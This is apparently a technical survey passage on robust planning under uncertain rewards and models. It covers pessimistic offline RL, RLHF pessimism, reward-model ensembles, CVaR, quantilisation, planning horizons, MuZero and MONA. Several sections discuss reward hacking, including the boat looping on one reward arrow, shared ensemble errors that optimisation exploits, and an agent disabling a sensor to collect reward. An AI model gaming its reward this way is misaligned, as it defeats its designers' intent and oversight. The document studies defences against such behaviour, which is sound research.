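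If training instead brings the largest regret to within 0.001 of the minimum, the mouse's return is within 0.001 of the best for every mix of these mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for an agent that can see the whole maze. In their experiments, training methods that search for high-regret mazes were less prone to the failure than training on randomly drawn mazes, though they did not always find a minimax-regret policy.

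The guarantee assumes that the reward signal is reliable in the rare mazes, because the set contains only mazes and the reward is treated as known. If the signal rewarded the corner whenever the cheese was elsewhere, training would teach the mouse to run to the corner. To guard against this, the designer would have to include the possible reward functions in the set as well.

### Robust planning with a hidden state

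A robust POMDP combines an uncertainty set with a hidden state. If only the reward is unknown, and the agent does not see its rewards, the linear program argument still holds over a finite horizon. The return of any policy is still linear in the reward, but the frequencies of actions after each history replace the state-action frequencies. The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the program for ten steps of the tiger problem would have about 36 million unknown frequencies. Robust planning is at least as hard as ordinary POMDP planning, which is the special case with a single candidate reward.

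Unknown transition or observation probabilities cause a further problem, because the Bayes filter needs them to compute the belief. Suppose the accuracy of listening in the tiger problem could be anywhere from 65 to 85 per cent. After two reports of "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left could be from about 0.78 to 0.97. At the low end of this range the agent should listen again, and at the high end it should open the right-hand door.

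The worst case is easy to find here because less accurate hearing is always worse. The optimal policy at 65 per cent accuracy is to wait until one side leads by five reports. This policy does better when hearing is more accurate, so it also has the best worst-case return over the whole range. If the accuracy is actually 85 per cent, the agent listens about 7.1 times per round instead of 2.7. In other problems, no single model is worst for every policy, and the planner has to track the belief about the hidden state that each possible model implies for the same history.

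Wang and colleagues instead suggest planning over visible states, with an opponent that may use the whole history, because a hidden variable makes the visible environment depend on its history from the agent's point of view. The robust Bellman equation holds for such an opponent in every row of the table above, so the planner does not need to maintain beliefs about the hidden variable.

This can give the opponent far too much power. In the tiger problem, the visible state could be the latest report. After the agent hears "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left could be high or low, depending on the earlier reports. If the opponent can choose any of these possible probabilities at every step, opening a door always risks a loss close to 100, so the agent listens forever.

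## Penalties and limits for uncertain reward estimates

A max-min planner gives an unlikely reward function as much weight as a likely one, which can make its policy far too cautious. A designer usually knows more than which reward functions are possible, such as how much data supports each estimate, how probable each reward function is, or how a trusted policy behaves. She can use any of this information to make the planner cautious only where it matters.

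### Pessimistic value iteration

An agent that plans from a fixed dataset cannot collect more data to check an estimate that looks too good. Suppose it must choose once among 101 actions, and each recorded reward is the action's true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One action has a true reward of 0.9 and 10,000 records. The other 100 have a true reward of 0 and one record each. The highest of those 100 records will be about 2.5 on average, so an agent that picks the highest estimate almost always picks a worthless action.

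Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the agent's choice depends on the same noise as the estimates. Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts a penalty Γ at every backup. For a plan of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the update at step t is:

Q̂ₜ(s, a) = r̂ₜ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P̂ₜ(s, a, s′) V̂ₜ₊₁(s′) − Γₜ(s, a)

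V̂ₜ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₜ(s, a)

Here r̂ and P̂ are estimates from the data. The algorithm also raises negative values to 0 and caps each value at the number of steps left. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that can still collect data usually adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty, because visiting an overrated state produces data that correct the estimate.

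With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the error in the backup for all states, actions and steps simultaneously. In the example, a penalty of 3.5/√N for an action with N records meets this condition with a probability of at least 95 per cent. It lowers the good action's estimate by 0.035 and the other actions' estimates by 3.5, so the agent picks the good action.

#### Why only good policies need coverage

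For a single choice, the bound on regret follows in three steps. Let a* be the best action and â the action the agent picks.

1. The true reward of â is at least its penalised estimate, because the penalty covers the error.
2. That estimate is at least as high as the penalised estimate of a*, because the agent picked â.
3. The penalised estimate of a* is at most 2Γ(a*) below its true reward. The original estimate may be too low by Γ(a*), and the agent subtracts another Γ(a*).

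The regret is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), and the penalty of the chosen action does not appear. Over many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

2 Σₜ E[Γₜ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the expectation follows the states and actions of the best policy. If the penalty is 0.02 at each of ten steps along the best policy's path, the agent loses at most 0.4, however little the data say about anything else. The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one. If the data cover only a decent policy, the agent does almost as well as that policy.

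This requires much less of the data than the guarantee in the section on low average error, which depended on the rarest state-action pair. The agent can also do better than whoever collected the data. Records of bad actions do no harm, even if they make up most of the data, as long as the collector took the good actions often enough.

Pessimism can't make up for data that poorly covers the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can do substantially better than pessimism in the worst case. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that depends on the number of features and the horizon.

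The size of the penalty matters in practice. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a penalty proportional to H/√n, where H is the horizon and n is the number of records, with one that replaces H by the estimated standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next value. If H is 100 and that standard deviation is 2, the main term of the second penalty is 50 times smaller.

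Subtracting a separate penalty from the estimated reward at each state amounts to planning for the lowest reward in an interval at each state, so the implied uncertainty set is rectangular. These worst-case errors add up along a path even if they could not all occur together. The intervals are narrow where there are many records, so the agent is cautious mainly in states with few records.

### Pessimism with rewards learned from comparisons

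In RLHF the agent has comparisons instead of recorded rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 0 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

The usual method picks the weights that make the recorded choices most likely, then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues show that this can fail even with arbitrarily many comparisons. Their example has four actions and true weights of −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

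| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons of actions 1 and 2, and a single comparison of actions 2 and 3. Annotators are noisy, so with probability 0.27 the single comparison favours action 2. The estimated weight of the first feature is then positive when n is large, and the agent picks action 1 or 2, which gives a regret of at least 1. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not help, because those actions have the same value for the first feature. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

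Their pessimistic version keeps every weight vector that fits the data well enough and scores each policy by the one that gives it the lowest value. This is a max-min problem whose uncertainty set comes from the data. If the set contains the true weights, action 1 cannot score above its true reward of −0.9, so the agent picks action 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. As n grows, the comparisons of actions 1 and 2 determine the second weight more precisely, and the agent eventually picks action 4. It can do this even though no annotator compared action 4 with anything, because with a linear reward the data need to cover only the features that a good policy relies on.

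Comparisons reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level, so the penalty depends on which response serves as the zero point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. Their guaranteed error bound, which shrinks as 1/√n, also holds only if the reward is linear. For non-linear rewards, their bound on the estimation error contains a term that does not vanish with more data. They note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks and regard a KL penalty as a rough substitute.

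### When the penalty is too small

All these guarantees assume that the penalty covers the error. If the error for the chosen action exceeds its penalty by e, the first step of the argument fails and the bound rises from 2Γ(a*) to 2Γ(a*) + e. In the earlier two-action example, the model assigns a reward of 1 to action b, which is worthless, and the correct reward of 0.9 to action a. With a penalty of 0.05 on b and none on a, the agent still chooses b, because 0.95 exceeds 0.9, and the regret is still 0.9. An oversized penalty is less dangerous because it only makes the agent miss some good options.

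A penalty such as 3.5/√N accounts only for random error. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the environment in which the agent will act. If a damaged sensor reads 1 whenever the house robot stands in the shower, a million readings shrink the penalty to 0.0035 but leave the reward estimate wrong.

No simple count of records is available for neural reward models. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), developers most often use an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreement measures uncertainty. Some other methods estimate how noisy the annotators' labels are, which is a different quantity. Annotators may agree completely about familiar kinds of responses while the model has no data on an unfamiliar kind.

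Members of an ensemble can be wrong together. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation σ, any two errors have correlation ρ, and there are K members. The average prediction then has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

while the expected variance among the members' predictions is only σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and K = 10, the average is typically wrong by about 0.95σ, but the members typically differ by only about 0.32σ. A penalty equal to the disagreement is therefore three times too small. Adding members barely helps, because the error can't fall below about 0.95σ.

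Ensembles that save memory by sharing parameters may make such correlation more likely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models that share a 2-billion-parameter language model. After some joint training, the researchers froze the shared model and trained only the ten final layers, which have 20,480 parameters in total. The ensemble takes hardly more memory than a single reward model. But if the shared model represents a harmful response and a harmless one in the same way, each member must give both responses the same score.

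*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles often reduced overoptimisation in experiments by Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues, especially when the members already differed before reward-model training. In the same experiments, all members shared some errors. A shared error is harmless if it raises the score of every response to a prompt equally, because the ranking stays the same. If it raises the scores of only some responses, such as long ones, optimisation can exploit it even when the ensemble averages its members' scores.

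Testing an uncertainty estimate is also hard. One test is whether the ensemble's variance is high where its squared error is high. *POETS* (2026) shows that even with perfectly calibrated, normally distributed errors, the correlation between the two is at most 1/√3, or about 0.577. This is because the variance gives the typical size of an error, but a particular error may be small by chance. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be a good result, though the penalty still won't distinguish many large errors from small ones.

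*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement among value estimates with variation among human ratings, and lowers an action's score when either is high. It explicitly assumes that some function of this measured uncertainty bounds the reward error. The boat race in the first section violates that assumption. Every model trained on the arrow rewards would learn the same numbers, so there would be no disagreement and no penalty, and the boat could still go back and forth on one arrow.

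### Planning for the worst few reward functions

If the designer has a probability for each candidate reward function, she can plan for the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average over the worst fraction α of cases. CVaR equals the expected value at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

The "cases" can be reward functions or chance events. For example, suppose the courier robot without feedback always leaves parcels at the door. If it serves one customer, who prefers the door with probability 0.7, its return is either 10 or −10. If it serves a new customer each day, 70 per cent of whom prefer the door, good and bad days partly cancel out. The expected return is 4 either way, but the standard deviation is 9.2 with one customer and 2.1 with many.

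Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider only the risk over reward functions. Their agent watches demonstrations and infers a probability distribution over the rewards that the demonstrator may have been pursuing. For each candidate reward function rᵢ, with probability pᵢ, a policy has an expected return Jᵢ, which already averages over chance events. They then maximise the CVaR of these expected returns, using the formula

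CVaR = max over c of [ c − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ · max(0, c − Jᵢ) ]

The number c is a threshold, and the sum measures how far returns fall short of it on average. At the best threshold, the formula gives the average of the worst fraction α of returns.

Because each Jᵢ is linear in the state-action frequencies μ, the planner can solve one linear program:

- Maximise c − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ,
- subject to zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ c − Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every i, and the equations that define the possible frequencies.

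The program makes each zᵢ as small as the constraints allow, so zᵢ equals the shortfall max(0, c − Jᵢ). As with max-min planning over a list of rewards, the set of rewards need not be rectangular. The agent must know the transition probabilities, and the plan does not account for anything the agent later learns about the reward.

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action with reward 1 and a bold action with reward 10 under one reward function and 0 under another. A max-min planner ignores the probabilities of the two functions and always takes the safe action. A planner that maximises CVaR, here the average reward over the worst 10 per cent of cases, takes the probabilities into account. If the bad reward function has probability 0.05, it accounts for half of those cases, so the bold action's CVaR is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 and the planner chooses it. If the bad function has probability 0.2,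 it accounts for all of them, so the bold action's CVaR is 0 and the planner chooses the safe action.

Brown and colleagues also optimise a weighted mix of expected return and CVaR, so a designer can make a vacuum cleaner less cautious than a car. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* extends the approach to problems with continuous states and unknown transitions, where the linear program no longer applies. The protection depends on how accurate the probabilities are. With 100 equally weighted samples from the distribution, the worst 1 per cent is a single reward function. A reward function that the demonstrations wrongly rule out gets no weight.

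The value at risk (VaR) is a quantile, the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of cases. It is harder to optimise than the CVaR, and Brown and colleagues note that optimising it over uncertain rewards is NP-hard. It also does not depend on how bad the returns beyond that edge are.

### A recursion for CVaR that fails

When the risk comes from chance events, the planner needs the whole distribution of returns, and the linear program above does not apply. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion that adds the current risk level to the state, and many later algorithms adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this recursion can give the wrong answer, however finely the planner divides the risk levels.

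The recursion starts from a correct formula for a fixed policy. Suppose the agent reaches state s with probability pₛ. The worst fraction α of all outcomes is spread over these states, with a share ζₛ in each, so within state s it consists of the worst fraction αζₛ/pₛ. Hence

CVaR at α = min over ζ of Σₛ ζₛ · (CVaR from s at level αζₛ/pₛ)

where the shares add up to 1 and αζₛ is at most pₛ. The minimum finds the split that captures the worst outcomes.

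To find the best policy, the planner should find each policy's worst split and then compare policies. The recursion reverses this order by picking the best action in every state for each split and then taking the minimum over splits. This lets the agent choose different actions for different splits, although it has to follow one policy.

Hau and colleagues prove the failure with a single decision at α = 0.5, and the example here has the same form. A fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms. In the first, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 40 or −20 with equal probability. In the second, it receives a reward of 10.

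If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the −20, which has probability 0.25, and a 0.25 probability share of the 10s, so the average is −5. The agent should therefore take the sure 0, and mixing the two actions does not help. The table shows what the recursion calculates for different shares of the worst half in the first room.

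| Share in first room | Sure 0 | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The correct CVaRs are the lowest values in the two middle columns, 0 and −5, so the true optimum is 0. The recursion instead uses the lowest value in the last column, 2.5, which no policy achieves. The two actions tie at the share that gives 2.5, so the recursion may return the gamble, whose CVaR is −5. A finer grid of risk levels brings the computed value closer to 2.5, not to 0.

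Hau and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy. They also found that a published recursion for the entropic value at risk (EVaR), a more cautious relative of CVaR, was wrong even for a fixed policy. Their corrected version also fails when the planner uses it to find the best policy.

Other recursions do work. The table covers plans with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

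| Objective | Exact method |
|---|---|
| Expected return, exponential utility | Recursion over the ordinary state |
| VaR | Recursion with the risk level added to the state |
| CVaR | For each threshold c, recursion with the running total of rewards added to the state |
| EVaR | For each exponential utility in its definition, recursion over the ordinary state |

For CVaR, once the threshold c is fixed, the formula from the previous subsection is an expected utility of the total reward, which the agent can optimise if it remembers the running total. The planner then keeps the best result over all thresholds. EVaR has a similar formula, with exponential utilities in place of thresholds. The running total can take many values, so tracking the risk level instead looked attractive because it always lies between 0 and 1.

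Which risk measure is easier to optimize thus depends on whether the risk comes from an uncertain reward or from random outcomes. When the reward is uncertain, CVaR leads to a linear program, while VaR is NP-hard. When outcomes are random, the risk-level recursion is valid for VaR but fails for CVaR.

### Quantilisation

Penalties and probabilities both require an estimate of how wrong the reward might be, whereas quantilisation needs only a trusted policy. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example of an agent that trades stocks to make money without regard for whether it crashes the market.

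A quantiliser ranks the possible actions by learned reward and keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted policy π₀'s probability. It then samples from these actions in proportion to their probability under π₀. With q = 0.01, it acts as π₀ does in the 1 per cent of cases with the highest learned reward.

The bound on harm takes one line. Restricting π₀ to a set of probability q divides the probabilities inside the set by q and sets the rest to 0. No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q. If each action a causes some harm c(a) ≥ 0, then

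Σₐ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ π₀(a) c(a)

The bound does not depend on the learned reward, so it holds however misleading that reward is. If the trusted trader causes a crash once in a million trades, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. The quantiliser also has the highest learned reward of any policy that respects the 1/q limit, because it moves as much probability as the limit allows to the top of the ranking.

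In the earlier three-action example of overoptimisation, action a has a reward of 0.5, action c has a reward of 0.9, and the model overrates the worthless action b. The trusted policy takes them 89.9, 10 and 0.1 per cent of the time.

| q | Probability of b | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusted policy) | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

At q = 0.1 the quantiliser replaces a with c almost completely and does better than any of the KL-penalised policies in the earlier table, the best of which reached 0.84. A KL penalty limits the average change in probability, but one rare action can still become very common. The choice of q matters, because at q = 0.001 the bound allows a thousandfold rise in harm, and the table shows that harm rises by the full amount.

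The limit applies equally to good actions. If the trusted policy takes an exceptionally good action once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000. The bound on expected harm is also relative to the trusted policy's own expected harm, so it guarantees little if that harm is large.

#### Many decisions in a row

If the agent quantilises at each of T steps, the probability of a whole sequence of actions can rise by a factor of 1/q at every step. The bound on expected harm becomes

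(1/q)ᵀ × the trusted policy's expected harm

With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is 10 billion. The quantiliser reaches the bound if harm requires ten particular actions in a row, each making up the top tenth of its ranking. The trusted policy would carry out that sequence once in 10 billion attempts, and the quantiliser would carry it out every time. A trader could cause a crash this way with a series of individually harmless orders.

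The factor stays at 1/q if each action causes its own harm and does not affect later states. The expected harm at each step then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total.

Planning with a limit at each step is easy because the limits at different states are independent. The Bellman equation therefore remains exact for the learned reward if its maximum ranges only over action probabilities of at most π₀(s, a)/q. The recursion finds the best policy within the limits, but it doesn't keep the harm from compounding.

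The agent can restore the 1/q bound by quantilising once over complete plans. It draws plans from the trusted policy, ranks them by estimated return, and picks at random from the best fraction q. The limit applies to the whole plan, so a recursion would have to track how much of the limit earlier steps have used. The limit also leaves much less room for improvement at each step. If ten steps share a total factor of 10 equally, each can use a fraction of about 0.79 and so discard only the worst 21 per cent of actions. With 100 steps, each can discard only about 2 per cent.

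## Shorter planning horizons with learned models and learned rewards

Besides limiting which actions an agent takes, a designer can reduce the effect of errors by having it plan fewer steps ahead. If the planner's model is correct, this cannot raise the true return, because the full-length plan is optimal. With a learned model or reward, a shorter plan can do better.

### How errors in the dynamics multiply

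Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner has learned both the rewards and the transition probabilities, which researchers also call the dynamics. Each learned reward is wrong by at most ε. For each state and action, the learned dynamics put at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next states. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, says that the model's value for any fixed policy is wrong by at most

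ε/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)²

In the simulation lemma's error bound, the reward term scales with the horizon 1/(1 − γ) and the transition term scales with its square. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proof compares the real and learned Bellman equations over one step.

1. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε.
2. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so sending a share p of the probability to the wrong states changes the discounted future value by at most γp/(1 − γ).
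3. The value of the next state is itself wrong by up to d, which adds at most γd.

Hence d ≤ ε + γp/(1 − γ) + γd, and solving for d gives the lemma. The horizon is squared because one wrong state can make every later reward wrong, and such an error can occur at every step.

The table compares a reward error of 0.01 with a transition error of 1 per cent.

| γ | Highest possible return | Loss of accuracy from reward error | From transition error, by the lemma | From transition error, exact worst case |
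|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 49.7 |

The last column uses Lobel and Parr's tighter bound. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap by at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, after 100 steps. The original proof simply adds up the errors, so its total for the misplaced probability exceeds 100 per cent after 100 steps.

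The tighter bound can't be improved. Suppose an agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 1 per cent chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is 50.3. The error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. For very small model errors, the two bounds nearly agree, so the error in value can grow with the square of the horizon.

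If the planner optimises a policy in the learned model, its loss is at most twice the value error, as it is for errors in the reward. At γ = 0.99, a 1 per cent transition error gives a bound of 99.5 out of 100, which is too loose to be useful.

These are worst cases, in which every mistake pushes the value in the same direction. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for models that are accurate only on average over the data. This version keeps the squared horizon and adds a term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data, so distribution shift matters for dynamics as well as for rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees require training the model differently, because a sharper analysis of the same error cannot provide them.

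### Rewards for states that never occur

A learned model can also produce states that do not exist. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows this with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot has a reward of −1, a hit earns 10, and a hit in the middle of a target earns 20. An explosion shows how much the agent has earned.

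In one version, the model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous screen. The patch is too small to show the bullet just below a target, so the model cannot predict the explosion correctly. Instead, it produces a garbled image that never occurs in the game.

No amount of real data can determine what reward the planner should give this image, because the image never appears in the data. Even a reward function that is correct on every real screen could give it any value. The natural choice is to check for explosions of the right shape and otherwise give 0, apart from the −1 for shooting. The planner then counts the penalty for every shot but never the reward of 20 for hitting the middle of a target. If a bullet takes five steps to get there, shooting is worth −1 + 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 10.8, at γ = 0.9. The planner values it at −1, so it has no reason to shoot.

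For planning, the best reward for the garbled image is 20, because that is what the agent would earn in the real game at that moment. Talvitie turns this idea into an error bound. Run the same actions in the real game and in the model, and let sₜ and zₜ be the real and predicted states at step t. For a plan of T steps, the average value error is at most

Σₜ γ^(t−1) E |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

Here R is the real reward, R̂ is the learned one, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The more familiar bound adds the reward error on real states to a term that treats every wrong state as if it made the reward as wrong as possible. Talvitie's bound is never larger, and a wrong state adds nothing to it if the reward is right. In principle, the predicted states could be unrelated to the real ones, as long as they produce the right rewards.

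The proof covers deterministic environments and simulated runs in which the actions do not depend on the current state. Simple planners often use such runs, choosing actions at random. Talvitie argues that a deterministic world can look random to an agent whose model is too simple for it. The bound does not account for how hard such a reward function is to learn. When rewards are rare, predicting a sequence of rewards may be harder than predicting the states.

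The fix is to train the reward function on the states the model predicts. In each round of training, the agent takes the same actions in the model and the real environment. It then trains the reward function to assign each predicted state the reward that the real environment gave at the same step. This requires restarting the environment from chosen situations, which is possible in a game but may not be with a physical robot.

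Talvitie tested the repair in three versions of Shooter. The planner evaluated each action with 50 random simulated runs of 20 steps, and he averaged the results over 50 trials. He compared a hand-written reward function, which was correct on all real screens, with one learned from real screens and one learned from predicted screens. He trained the dynamics model either on real states only or partly on its own predictions.

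- When the model could represent the game perfectly, most combinations worked well. With dynamics trained on the model's own predictions, even the reward function learned from real screens did better than the hand-written one, because it happened to give sensible values to slightly wrong images.
- When the middle of each target moved from side to side, the model could not predict that movement, although it could predict everything else. Small errors then spread through the simulated runs. With dynamics trained on real states, only the reward function learned from predicted screens did better than random play.
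- When the patch was too small to predict explosions, the hand-written reward function failed with both kinds of dynamics. Training both the dynamics and the reward function on predicted states gave results comparable to planning with a perfect model.

The planner in these tests did badly even though its reward function was correct in every real situation. A designer who checks the reward and the dynamics separately could therefore approve both and still get a useless plan. But the fix trains the agent to predict whatever reward the environment gives, so it does not protect against errors in that reward.

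### The discount factor as a control on overfitting

Even if the model contains only real states, too little data can make a long plan worse than a short one. Suppose a prospector can earn 0.5 a day working a known seam or search for a rich one. A day of searching earns nothing but finds the rich seam with probability 0.002, after which the prospector earns 1 every day. The data cover 50 days of searching, and one of them was successful, which has about a one in ten chance of happening. The estimated probability is 0.02, ten times too high.

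With the true discount factor of 0.99, working is worth 50. Searching appears to be worth 66.4, so the planner searches, but searching is really worth only 16.5. If the planner uses a discount factor of 0.9, working is worth 5 and searching appears to be worth only 1.5, so it chooses to work and avoids a loss of 33.5. But if the probability really were 0.02, the planner would lose 16.4 by using the shorter horizon.

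Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this trade-off. The planner computes a policy with a discount factor γ, while the true objective uses a larger one, γ₀. The planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and estimates the transition probabilities from n records of every state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in true return is at most

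[1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²] · √(log(2|S||A|N/δ) / 2n)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ. The term in the first brackets is the possible loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The rest comes from errors in the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks as the data increase.

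N is the link to overfitting, in which a learner with too many options picks one that fits the noise in its data. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so if no two actions tie, N is 1 and errors in the transition probabilities cannot change the policy. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from the list. If some state does not offer the highest reward, the list eventually grows to at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

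The bound explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is far too loose to use for choosing one. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ₀ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and N fixed at 1,024, the bound favours a horizon of 10 steps only when there are about 11,000 records of every state-action pair. Even then, it allows a loss of 95 out of 100.

Jiang and colleagues measured this effect in 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each MDP, they estimated both rewards and transitions from between 5 and 50 runs of ten random actions, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 records per state-action pair. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and rose with the amount of data. The same relationship held in almost every individual MDP.

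The designer doesn't know the best discount factor in advance, but can estimate it by cross-validation. This method splits the data into parts, plans with a model built from most of them, and scores the policy in a model built from the part left out. With three parts, the loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data tested. The method is not fully reliable, because a model built from a few records may make the world look less random than it is and so favour short-sighted policies.

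The effect also appears when the simulator is perfect but the planner can run only a limited number of simulations. On RockSample, a partially observable problem in which episodes usually last hundreds of steps, Jiang and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. An intermediate depth was always best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations, as it did for PF-MCTQ.

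Using the same planning horizon in every state may be unnecessarily crude. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error builds up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. The agent learned good policies with less experience than the methods it was compared with.

### Agents that predict only what planning needs

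If planning needs only the right rewards and values, a model does not have to predict the world in detail. *MuZero*, a program that DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), takes this approach. It has three learned parts:

- A representation function turns observations into an abstract state.
- A dynamics function takes an abstract state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next abstract state.
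- A prediction function gives the value of an abstract state and a policy, which assigns each action a probability.

MuZero runs a tree search over these abstract states and uses the predicted value where the search stops. During training, it runs a recorded sequence of real actions through its model and adjusts all three parts so that the predicted rewards match the recorded ones, and the predicted values and policies match targets that come partly from the search. Training does not require an abstract state to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

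The reward predictor therefore learns from states the model produces, as in Talvitie's repair. Researchers call a model *value equivalent* if planning in it gives the same values as planning in the real environment, even if its states look nothing like the real ones. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training loss as a way to learn such a model.

MuZero's success in board games and Atari shows that an agent can plan well with this kind of model, but not that the model is accurate for every plan. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tests the trained models and finds that they generally cannot evaluate policies accurately, especially policies far from those that collected the data. Planning from scratch in the learned model was therefore ineffective. In normal use, MuZero's search favours actions that the learned policy already considers likely. This keeps the search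 in areas where the model is more accurate, but it also limits how much planning can improve the policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists successors to MuZero including EfficientZero, Gumbel MuZero and Stochastic MuZero, and still treats predicting rewards, values and policies as the central idea. Other recent agents that plan with learned models also look only a short way ahead. According to *HaM-World* (2026), the official version of the TD-MPC2 agent plans three steps ahead and replans after each new observation.

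*HaM-World* also varies its agent's planning horizon while keeping the trained model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, return on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the agent's usual horizon of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. On the fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, return was still higher than at 6 steps. Model errors probably explain much of the decline, but longer action sequences are also harder to search with the same number of samples, and the test does not separate the two effects.

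A short search can still serve a long-term objective. MuZero's value predictions estimate the rewards beyond the end of the search, so even a one-step search accounts for the whole return. If the environment's reward is mistaken, as in the boat race, the predicted values contain the same mistake.

### MONA: replacing future reward with approval

If reward errors are small everywhere, the possible loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. A big error that the agent can reach only through several steps is more dangerous. For example, the agent might disable a sensor and then collect rewards the sensor would have prevented. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to remove the incentive for such plans.

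They call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two actions are needed together, and neither is enough alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

- Ordinary objective: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + γ E v(s′)
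- MONA: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a)

In the ordinary objective, v(s′) is the value of the next state, calculated from all later rewards. MONA replaces it with A(s, a), the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

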